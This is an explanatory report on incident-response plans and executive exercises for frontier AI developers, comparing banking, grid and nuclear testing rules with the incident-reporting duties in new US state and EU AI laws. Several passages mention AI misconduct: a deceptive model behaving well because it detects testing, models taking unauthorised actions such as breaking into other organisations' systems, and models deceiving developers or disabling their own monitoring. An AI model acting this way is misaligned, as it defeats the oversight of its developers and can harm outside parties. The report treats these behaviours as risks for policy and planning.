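# Incident-response planning and executive exercises for frontier AI developers

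## What a response plan and an exercise are, and what a frontier developer must be ready for

An incident-response plan sets out in writing who does what, and who may decide what, in a defined kind of emergency. Banks, hospitals and power companies keep such plans for attacks on their computers, and many rehearse them in exercises, where staff work through an invented emergency. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need similar plans. A thief may copy one of their models, a customer may use one to do serious harm, or the company's own staff may find that a model already on sale is more dangerous than they believed. Most of the vocabulary for handling such events comes from two older fields, cybersecurity and civil emergency management.

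### The response cycle

In incident response, an organisation prepares, detects and identifies the problem, contains the damage, removes the cause, recovers, and then uses what it learned to prepare better for the next incident. An ordinary example is an attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), publishes a fictional ransomware attack for banks to rehearse, which unfolds over ten days.

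On Day 1 CISA and the FBI warn that an attacker is breaking into companies that supply banks with technology. On Day 6 the bank's accounts department receives an email, apparently from its supplier, with an attached invoice that will not open. Staff contact the supplier, which says it sent nothing. On Day 7 employees cannot reach their cloud applications, and the IT department discovers that someone has copied a small amount of customer data, though by Day 8 the amount is large. On the morning of Day 9 computers across the bank restart and show a demand for $5 million in cryptocurrency, and customers can no longer pay bills or move money online. By that evening national news outlets are reporting on the outages, and on Day 10 people across the region try to withdraw their money and close their accounts.

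Preparation is what the bank did before Day 1, such as writing the plan, training the accounts staff to distrust unexpected invoices, and keeping backups where an attacker cannot reach them. Detection and analysis last from Day 6, when the bank gets a real warning, to Day 8, when it learns the scale of the theft. Containment means stopping the spread, such as by disconnecting infected machines and cutting off the supplier's access to the network. Eradication means removing the cause. The bank has to delete the malicious software and also close the way in, because an attacker whose stolen passwords still work can return. Recovery means restoring services from clean copies. CISA suggests asking participants what they would do if their technical staff could not confirm that the restored systems and data were sound.

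Recovery can also be slow. According to CISA, ransomware hit a cloud provider that served US credit unions in November 2023, affecting about 60 of its customers. More than two weeks passed between the provider confirming the break-in and the regulator confirming that the credit unions were fully operational.

Delays of this kind have changed how specialists draw the cycle. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, replaces the four-phase circle from the agency's 2012 edition. Under the older model, a separate team handled each incident, usually within a day or two, and reviewed it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so the guide recommends that staff share lessons as soon as they find them, even during the response. The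 new model has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). The first three are general risk management, which supports a response but is not part of it. Organisations may keep whichever model suits them, and the bank would have to take much the same steps under either.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Nelson and colleagues use "event" for anything observable on a computer system, such as a login attempt, and take their narrower definition of "incident" from a 2014 US federal law. An occurrence is an incident if it actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it breaks, or imminently threatens to break, the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies.

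Cybersecurity exists to protect the three properties in the first half of that definition. Information is confidential if only people with permission can read it. It has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission, and it is available if the people entitled to use it can do so when they need to. The bank lost confidentiality when the attacker copied its customer records, and availability when the attacker locked its systems. The bank cannot know whether it also lost integrity until it has checked its data, which is one reason recovery takes so long.

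### Kinds of exercise

Organisations can rehearse a plan in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of it people carry out. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, separates discussion-based exercises from operations-based ones. The table gives its definitions of the four most relevant types, with examples for the bank.

| Type | What participants do | What it might look like at the bank |
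|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss an invented emergency with a facilitator, without touching live systems | Managers talk through whether to pay the $5 million |
| Drill | Carry out a single operation or function | IT staff restore one database from its backup |
| Functional exercise | Do their own jobs in real time against a simulated emergency, usually without moving real people or equipment | The crisis team works for an afternoon while exercise staff play customers and reporters |
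| Full-scale exercise | Respond in real time, often alongside other organisations, and move real people and equipment | The bank, its supplier and public agencies switch to backup sites together |

A tabletop exercise takes little time; CISA's version for banks lasts three hours, including a break. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains that in the simplest form the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced form, the facilitator hands out prepared messages that change the scenario, perhaps as a written note or a simulated telephone call. These messages are called injects. An inject gives participants new information that forces them to make a decision, as the ransom note on Day 9 does. Hurley, a reporter for the trade publication IT Brew, heard of a less obvious inject from a consultant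 who runs exercises for energy companies, in which participants learn that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. The group quickly finds out whether anybody else has the authority to act.

Because a tabletop exercise is a discussion, it can reveal that two managers each believe the other decides about ransom payments, but not whether the backups work. For that an organisation needs a test, which *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes as a measured check that a system or component operates as the plan assumes. One of its examples is checking whether a chain of emergency telephone calls reaches everyone within a set time. A good record in tabletop exercises therefore provides some evidence about a company's people and plan, but little about its equipment.

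Participants usually hold a short debriefing, the "hotwash", straight after an exercise. The after-action report is the lasting written record of what an exercise or a real incident showed and what the organisation will change. Grance and colleagues define it only as a document of findings and recommendations, but later American practice adds an improvement plan. The *Role of Transportation Management Centers in Emergency Operations Guidebook*, which the US highway agency FHWA wrote for traffic control centres, describes one document in two parts. The first contains observations and recommendations, and the second lists corrective actions, each with a responsible party and a target for completion.

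### Why senior executives matter

Several of the bank's hardest choices are not technical. CISA asks participants how their organisation would decide whether to pay a ransom, who can authorise a switch to manual processes, and who is responsible for legally required notifications. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may have authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service.

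Some decisions in an incident need executives more for their authority than for their expertise. An engineer may be able to switch a product off in a minute, and may be right to want to, but doing so can break contracts with thousands of customers and give up a large part of the company's income. Telling a government that something has gone badly wrong also commits the company, because the statement is difficult to take back. Only the people who answer for the whole company, or those to whom they have delegated the power, can properly make these decisions.

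For this reason technical staff and executives need to practise different things. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, told Hurley that a technical team might practise its documented procedures and note where it has to improvise. Executives might practise deciding about the ransom and about "materiality", roughly whether an incident is important enough that investors would need to know, while weighing financial, legal, operational and reputational risks.

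An exercise can easily leave out the people who would make the decisions in a real incident. CISA's manual for banks distinguishes players, who discuss and act, from observers, who watch and may ask questions, and it lists senior leadership among the possible observers. The manual is a template that a bank can change, but if the bank keeps that list, the people who practise deciding whether to pay a ransom may be people who would never make that decision. An executive exercise avoids this problem by definition, because its participants include the senior managers responsible for the decisions being tested. Some regulations require management to be present, including New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, Part 500.

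Executives can be slow to reach and often know less than the staff on duty. A plan can partly address this if executives agree in advance on a trigger, an observation that starts a response, and let a duty officer act on it alone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework for frontier AI from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, places both triggers and decision-making authority in the preparation stage. A senior person must still be willing to delegate that authority, and an exercise is a relatively low-risk way to find out whether they are.

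### What a frontier developer holds and does

The main product of training an AI model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. A developer whose weights are stolen, like a bank whose customer records are stolen, still has the original but cannot make the thief give up the copy.

A developer usually has several models at once. Some are internal, meaning that they are still in training or under test, or that only the company's own staff use them. Others are deployed, meaning that people outside the company can use them. Developers usually serve deployed models over the internet, through a website or a programming interface (API) that customers connect their own software to. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. In an open-weight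 release, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download.

The choice between these routes determines much of what a response can achieve. A developer that still controls access can make a deployment correction, which is a change to a released model or to access to it. The correction may be as small as banning one user or as large as withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models whose developers control access, because such restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is openly available. They advise developers to carefully handle the intermediate case, in which a business partner holds a copy of the weights.

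Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. One threshold might be that a model could give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers try to find out whether a model has reached any of these thresholds before they release it.

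O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers need a response plan even if they test a model before release. Testers cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model, and some forms of misuse appear only when a model interacts with real customers and other software. A deceptive model might also behave well because it has inferred that it is being tested. A model can become more capable after release, when outside researchers connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it, or when the developer ships small updates without testing each one. O'Brien and colleagues base their argument on reasoning and past surprises, and do not count how often tests miss something serious. That is probably enough to justify planning, since a plan is worth having even if emergencies are rare.

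### The emergencies

Four kinds of emergency recur in discussions of frontier developers:

- **Stolen weights.** An outsider or an employee copies the weights of a model and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.
- **Misuse of a deployed model.** A user turns a model that is available to the public to a seriously harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack.
- **A dangerous capability discovered.** The developer or someone outside it finds that a model can do something dangerous that earlier tests had missed.
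- **A model acting without authorisation.** A model that can operate computers by itself takes a step that nobody permitted, such as breaking into another organisation's systems, as happened at more than one developer in 2026.

The theft of weights is a breach of confidentiality that a bank's security team would recognise. Misuse is less familiar. In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests to its model after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes it practical to build agents, programs in which the model pursues a task through many steps. The company then learns from journalists that agents running on its model are helping to destabilise the government of a small country. Nobody has broken into the company's computers, which are working as designed, and customers can still reach the service. The first half of the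 legal definition of an incident does not obviously cover this, but the second half might if the company's acceptable-use policy forbids such campaigns.

Discovering a dangerous capability is even further from the bank's experience. There may be no attacker or victim yet, and the model behaves exactly as it did the day before. The developer has learned that the model can do something dangerous and has to decide whether to keep it running.

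## How regulated sectors require plans to be tested, and who must take part

Financial, electricity and nuclear regulators require companies to keep emergency plans and test them. They differ in how often tests happen, who watches them and whether senior managers must attend. The dispute over senior managers is clearest in New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, since the drafts required the chief executive to take part in the tests but the final version does not.

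Part 500 of Title 23 of New York's regulations has applied since March 2017 to companies that hold a licence or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The New York State Department of Financial Services writes and enforces the rule, and has a role in overseeing frontier developers. The department rewrote much of the rule in its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). Section 500.16 covers incident response, and its new requirements took effect on 1 November 2024, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023). Companies are exempt from the section if they have fewer than 20 employees, less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue or less than $15 million in assets.

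### What New York requires in the plan

A company's incident-response plan must enable it to respond promptly to, and recover from, any cybersecurity event that materially affects its information systems or the working of any part of its business. A "cybersecurity event" is any act or attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorised access to an information system, or to disrupt or misuse it. The plan has to deal with different types of event, including ransomware, and cover nine topics:

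- the plan's goals
- internal processes for responding
- clear roles, responsibilities and "levels of decision-making authority"
- communications inside and outside the company
- what the company must do to fix weaknesses it finds
- documentation and reporting
- recovery from backups
- a root cause analysis
- updates to the plan itself

The third topic matters most for executives. The bank in CISA's ransomware scenario would not satisfy it with a plan that described how to disconnect infected machines but did not specify who may approve a $5 million payment. The rule lets the company choose the decision-maker, but the company must make that choice and write it down.

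The requirements for recovery from backups and root cause analysis are new since 2017. A root cause analysis must explain how and why the event happened, how it affected the business and what the company will do to prevent another. The department added this requirement in June 2023, after commenters stressed the value of examining an incident afterwards (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2023, *NYDFS Proposes Revisions to Second Set of Amendments to the Cybersecurity Regulation*).

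Companies also need a business continuity and disaster recovery plan to keep the business running while they respond to an attack under the incident-response plan. The continuity plan identifies the data, facilities, staff and outside suppliers that the company cannot operate without, and names the supervisor responsible for each part of the plan. It also sets out how to reach employees, regulators, suppliers and the board during a disruption, how to restore critical systems, and how to keep copies of essential information at another site.

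Three shorter clauses make the plans usable. Every employee who needs a plan must have access to a current copy, "including during a cybersecurity event". A bank would break this clause if its only copy were on a network that an attacker had locked. Employees responsible for carrying out the plans must receive training in their roles. The company must also maintain backups that can restore its material operations, and adequately protect them from alteration or destruction.

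### The yearly test

The 2017 version required a company to write a plan but not to test it. Since the amendment, each company must at least once a year test both plans "with all staff and management critical to the response", revise them as necessary, and test its ability to restore critical data and systems from backups. The codified text on Justia has the same wording.

The rule does not define a test. In an August 2023 letter, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, two trade associations, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), asked the department to add the words "including tabletop exercises". The department did not add them. Lawyers seem to assume that a tabletop exercise counts anyway, since Debevoise & Plimpton discusses the clause under the heading "Tabletop Exercises and Other Testing".

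A discussion is much less likely to satisfy the separate requirement on backups, because the company must test its *ability* to restore its systems.

No outsider has to observe either test, and the company does not have to score the tests or send the results to the department. For five years, it must keep the records that support its annual statement of compliance, and the department can ask to see them. A company could therefore run undemanding annual exercises for a long time before anyone outside noticed.

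SIFMA and BPI also objected to testing every year. They counted the test among many yearly duties, including risk assessments, audits, penetration tests and access reviews, and proposed that companies do most of these at least every three years, depending on risk. The department kept the yearly test. It had already rejected a similar request about yearly approval of cybersecurity policies, saying that threats change constantly and that yearly approval was not overly burdensome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Regulation 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a critical letter, reproduces that reply.

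### How the chief executive left the text

The department published three drafts of the amendment and considered more than 1,200 comments before adopting it, according to Privacy Security Academy's *NYDFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024). The clause on who attends the test changed with each draft.

In its July 2022 draft, the New York Department of Financial Services required the CEO to take part in testing the incident-response plan. In November 2022 it replaced "CEO" with "highest-ranking executive". The change probably did not weaken the requirement. Some licensed companies are subsidiaries without a CEO, and Debevoise & Plimpton's *NYDFS Publishes Official Amendments To Its Cybersecurity Regulation* (2022) explains that under the July wording the duty might have fallen on the parent company's CEO. The new wording clarified that the duty falls on the most senior person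 at the licensed company itself.

The November draft seems to have required the highest-ranking executive to take part only in the test of the incident-response plan. SIFMA and BPI returned a marked-up copy of that draft in January 2023, with an earlier letter also titled *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023). In that copy, senior officers had to join the continuity test but the highest-ranking executive did not. In June 2023 the department revised the draft to require companies to test both plans every year with senior officers and the highest-ranking executive, according to NYU's *NYDFS Proposes Updated Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation*. The National Law Review's *NYDFS Revises Its Proposed Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* quotes the wording for the continuity test as "all staff critical to the response, including senior officers and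 the highest-ranking executive".

SIFMA and BPI responded in August that they would prefer to let the highest-ranking executive choose between taking part in the tests and receiving a briefing about them. Failing that, they asked that the executive attend the continuity test only about every three years. They argued that CEOs have little time and that it would be "more effective and practical" for them to join the incident-response test than the more technical continuity test.

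The department adopted neither proposal. In November 2023 it deleted the reference to senior officers and the highest-ranking executive and added the word "management", so the final text reads "all staff and management critical to the response". The department published a 38-page reply to comments with the final text. Debevoise & Plimpton treats the final changes in general as a response to the comments, but gives no separate reason for this deletion. The timing suggests that the associations' objection had some effect, although the result was not what they had asked for. They had argued that a CEO's time was better spent attending the incident-response test, and the department dropped the express requirement to attend that test as well.

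Whether a CEO must take part in a test now depends largely on the company's own plan. If the bank's plan reserves the ransom decision for the CEO, then on a natural reading she is part of the management critical to the response, and a test without her does not meet the rule. Briefing her afterwards would not be enough, because the final text does not allow it as an alternative. If the plan gives the decision to the chief operating officer instead, he must attend and the CEO does not have to.

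This makes some sense, because the person who would make the decision most needs the practice, whatever their title, and a rule that named only the CEO could bring the wrong people to the exercise. But a company can also excuse its CEO by delegating on paper a decision that she would take back within an hour of a real attack. The department would have trouble discovering this before an incident, though afterward it could compare the plan with what people did.

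### The yearly certificate

Chief executives must sign a statement that covers the test, even if they do not attend it. By 15 April each year, a company must send the department either a certification that it "materially complied" with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. In an acknowledgment, the company also identifies each section it failed to meet, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for fixing the problems or confirms that it has already fixed them.

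The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the cybersecurity programme, must both sign the certification. If the company has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for the programme signs instead. Debevoise & Plimpton notes that the 2017 rule required only one senior officer's signature. The certification must be based on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance.

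The word "materially" was a concession to SIFMA and BPI, which pointed out that earlier drafts, by requiring companies to certify compliance without qualification, could punish trivial lapses, such as a server that briefly dropped out of a security scan after a system change. The department accepted the point in June 2023. According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, the department acknowledged in its reply to comments that a company that has violated the rule may still be able to certify material compliance.

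Debevoise & Plimpton points out that the people who sign the certificate vouch for dozens of requirements over a whole year, whereas a check on a single day might once have been enough. Companies will need a way to track gaps as they appear and decide which are material. The certificate due in April 2026 was the first to cover a full calendar year under the new wording of section 500.16.

A CEO who signs is personally telling the regulator that the company did what it had to do, which gives her a reason to ask whether the test took place, who was there and what went wrong. The strength of that reason will vary, because the test is one item among dozens and an executive who trusts her CISO may sign without asking about any of them. Signing also doesn't give her any practice in deciding whether to pay a ransom.

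### Industry's objections and the department's replies

SIFMA and BPI made roughly that prediction in January 2023. They wrote that highest-ranking executives are "often a few degrees removed" from running the cybersecurity programme, so the CISO's certification would simply feed into the executive's and the process would become "a paper-pushing exercise". They suggested letting a senior officer who reports directly to the top executive sign in the executive's place. In August they repeated the objection, adding that CEOs usually delegate cybersecurity to someone better placed to certify. The department kept the requirement for the executive's signature.

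The department explains its reasoning most clearly in its replies about boards of directors, where companies raised much the same complaint. Several had asked that a senior officer approve cybersecurity policies instead of the board. In the replies that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reproduces, the department answered that a board cannot oversee risks it does not know about. It called board approval "the most effective way" to make sure the board knew, and better than relying on an intermediary to pass the information on. Companies also complained that directors lack the expertise, and the department replied that directors need enough understanding to exercise oversight and may use advisers.

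It dropped or weakened requirements that would have drawn directors into running the company. It deleted a phrase that had boards "provide direction to management" on cybersecurity risk, and required "sufficient understanding" instead of "expertise and knowledge". Removing the CEO from the test while still requiring the CEO's signature fits this pattern, in which senior people must know and answer for what happens but need not do the work themselves. This approach suits exercises less well, because only senior people can do some of the work in an incident, such as approving a ransom payment.

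The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected more broadly that prescriptive rules encourage a "compliance mindset", in which leaders believe they have met their obligations once they have ticked off the requirements, and so feel safer than they are. It also wanted legal protection (a safe harbour) for companies that could show they had followed the rule. The department declined. It was particularly worried about protecting companies that filed an acknowledgment, because many might file one just to avoid enforcement, and the failings they disclosed could be very serious.

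The Chamber's worry about compliance for its own sake is fair when applied to exercises, because a company can meet a yearly deadline with an easy scenario and a short meeting. But this doesn't show that companies would run better exercises without a deadline. The associations offer no data on what happens when CEOs attend, and the department's replies on boards also rest on reasoning rather than data. A later section considers whether exercises improve performance at all.

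### Banks in Europe, the power grid and nuclear plants

Other regulators have set different rules for how plans are tested and who must take part. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote CIP-008-6, a mandatory standard for companies that run the North American high-voltage grid. The main US requirements for nuclear power plants are in section 50.47 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations and in Appendix E to Part 50.

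| | New York, Part 500 | EU, DORA | Grid, CIP-008-6 | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often** | Yearly | Yearly, and after substantive changes to critical systems; selected firms also face a simulated attack, usually every three years | Every 15 calendar months | Every two years, with drills in between |
| **Kind of test** | Company's choice, plus a test of restoring from backups | Scenarios that include cyberattacks and switching to backup systems; the simulated attack is on live systems | Tabletop exercise, operational exercise or response to a real reportable incident | Exercise of the plant's plan and of state and local plans |
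| **Who attends** | Staff and management critical to the response | No executive named; the board must approve and review the plans | Not specified | The plant's emergency organisation, with state and local authorities |
| **Who observes or grades** | No outsider; the department can inspect records | Supervisors review the results of the simulated attack | No outsider; auditors check records later | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors at the plant, FEMA outside it |
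| **What follows a failure** | Revised plan, admission of non-compliance if material, possible penalty | Repairs to the weaknesses found; penalties under national law | Written lessons within 90 days; possible fines for a late or missing test | Correction, possibly a repeat exercise, and in the end possible shutdown |

DORA gives the board more duties than New York does, but it does not require directors to take part in an exercise, so they may never have practised making a decision. The board, which DORA calls the "management body", has final responsibility for the firm's technology risk. It must approve the response and recovery plans, review them periodically, and keep its knowledge up to date through regular training. A supplementary regulation of 2024 also requires firms to report to the board any deficiencies they find when testing their continuity plans.

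The simulated attack, which DORA calls threat-led penetration testing, is the most demanding technical test of the four regimes. Supervisors choose which firms must undergo it. Testers imitate real attackers' methods against live systems, without the knowledge of the firm's defenders. The firm learns whether its staff would notice an intruder, which no tabletop exercise can reveal because the facilitator announces the intrusion. Afterwards the authority attests that the firm ran the test according to the rules, but does not certify that its defences are adequate.

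CIP-008-6 is the easiest of the four to satisfy. A company can use a "paper drill", and if it has responded to a real reportable incident within the period, it need not hold an exercise. This exemption makes some sense because a real attack tests a plan better than an invented one, but people who handled a small incident may never have faced the decisions that a large one would require. The standard is stricter about how the test is run and followed up. Staff must follow the plan during the test and record any departures from it. Within 90 days, the company must document what it learned, or that it learned nothing, update the plan, and tell everyone with a role in it about the changes. NERC grades the seriousness of a missed test by how late it is. A test up to one month late is in the lowest category and one more than three months late is in the highest, so an auditor can apply the scale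 without judging whether the exercise was good.

Every two years, a US nuclear plant's emergency organisation must work through a simulated accident. It must show that it can assess the damage, classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend measures to protect the public. State and local authorities also exercise their own plans. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watch the exercise at the plant and check whether the operator's own critique identifies the mistakes they saw. This check is unusual, and it makes it harder for a company to write a flattering after-action report.

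The NRC also tries to keep staff from predicting how exercises will unfold. Operators have to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, which must include an armed attack on the plant, an emergency that escalates rapidly, and an accident that releases little or no radiation. Without the last of these, staff might come to expect a release in every exercise and recommend an evacuation out of habit.

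If an exercise goes so badly that the NRC cannot be confident the plan would protect the public, the operator must hold another. If the NRC formally finds a plant's emergency preparedness inadequate and the operator does not correct the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. These rules may change, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

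None of the four regimes requires the CEO by title to take part. The nuclear rules come closest to testing the real decision-makers, because the people who hold the emergency roles must perform them in front of inspectors. That works only because the inspectors know fairly well what a correct response looks like. The US developed this system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its regulators have watched many exercises since. A regulator without that experience would find it easier to check dates and attendance lists, as regulators do in New York and for the electric grid.

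### Penalties

Under New York's amendment, a company commits a violation if it fails even once to meet an obligation, or if it materially fails to comply with any section for 24 hours. In setting a penalty, the New York State Department of Financial Services must consider, among other things, the company's good faith, its history, the harm to consumers, whether it gave false or misleading information, and how far its board took part in the violation. Several of these factors would count against a company that skipped its yearly test and certified compliance anyway.

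Regulators often penalize poor planning together with other failures. In March 2018 the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliated exchanges agreed to pay $14 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The SEC found that two of the exchanges had not met its requirements for business continuity and disaster recovery. It was the SEC's first case under Regulation SCI, its rule on the resilience of market technology. The settlement also covered unrelated failures in how the exchanges ran trading, so it does not establish what the penalty for inadequate planning alone would have been.

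## What AI laws ask of developers' incident response

Laws on frontier AI require less emergency planning than the rules for banks, power companies and nuclear plants do. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they respond to the most serious incidents, and require all frontier developers to report such incidents to the state. The EU also requires reports. None of these laws requires developers to test their incident-response plans or executives to take part in exercises.

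The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and in March 2026 the state replaced its text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

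### What a developer has to write

The three state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, combined with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". In Illinois this duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

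A framework must cover ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". All three statutes use this phrase, and none specifies what the response should contain. Other subjects bear on emergencies less directly, such as protecting unreleased model weights from theft and managing the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents its oversight. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A paragraph of general principles would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

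New York's Part 500 is much more specific, since it requires financial companies to record who has authority to make which decisions. An AI developer could probably publish a compliant framework without saying who may withdraw a dangerous model from sale.

The framework is also a public document. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A company that wants a usable plan, with names, telephone numbers and technical steps, will have to write a separate internal one, which the state laws do not expressly require.

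A developer's own promises can still bind it. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its framework, so one that promises two executive exercises a year in that document is legally required to hold them. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the text vague, since a developer that promises no exercises has no such duty. A developer cannot quietly delete a promise later, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

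### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident", and they define the term almost word for word alike. It covers four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury
2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes real
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
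4. a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under the first limb, a developer must report the theft of model weights only once it has led to death or injury. A developer might therefore learn that a foreign intelligence service has copied its most capable model and have no duty to report it.

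The RAISE Act covered more incidents before it was amended. An earlier National Law Review article says these included theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, their accidental release and their "escape". According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft could have met that test before the thief used the model. The amended Act requires an injury, as California's law does.

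SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly, counting weight theft that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. These employees may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer could therefore be legally protected for reporting a theft that her employer has no duty to report.

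The second part depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

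None of the statutes defines "loss of control" in the third limb. Whatever it means, financial damage alone is not enough to satisfy it.

Only the fourth limb can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. A developer that finds a model disabling its own monitoring during ordinary work would have to consider this limb and judge whether the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Two careful companies could disagree about that, and the statutes let each company choose who decides. A later section examines further gaps that appear when the four limbs are applied to real and invented cases.

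### When the clock starts, and who receives the report

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but uses only reasonable belief as the starting point.

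Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday engineers find signs in the logs that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that meets the fourth limb, and they confirm it on Friday. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief on Monday, the Illinois report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the engineers have confirmed the incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday, which would make its report due 15 days later, on a Saturday.

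New York's law joins the two starting points for its deadline with "or", so a company might claim that it may wait for its own determination and count from then. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from after mid-November 2026, advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

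New York's legislators chose the shorter deadline deliberately. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders negotiated a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have taken place. A lawyer writing on JD Supra predicts that companies may build their response procedures around New York's deadline. No state requires this, but it would be sensible, since a company that can meet 72 hours can also meet 15 days.

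All three states set a shorter deadline for immediate danger. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statutes give law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples but let the developer choose, so a good plan would settle in advance whom to call. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Under the first limb, if thieves have copied a model and appear to be preparing an attack with it, neither deadline starts until somebody is hurt.

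The report can be short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and the developer may amend it later. The reporting systems in all three states also have to record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the root cause, describe its response or say what it will change, so the report contains much less than an after-action report.

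Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. The California Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The states will publish yearly summaries of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The exemption protects developers that report candidly, but another developer with the same weakness may wait a long time to learn about it from the state.

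Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to trouble that has not yet become a critical safety incident, but they need not describe particular events.

Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have the same duty to report as large developers, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

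### The European duties

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

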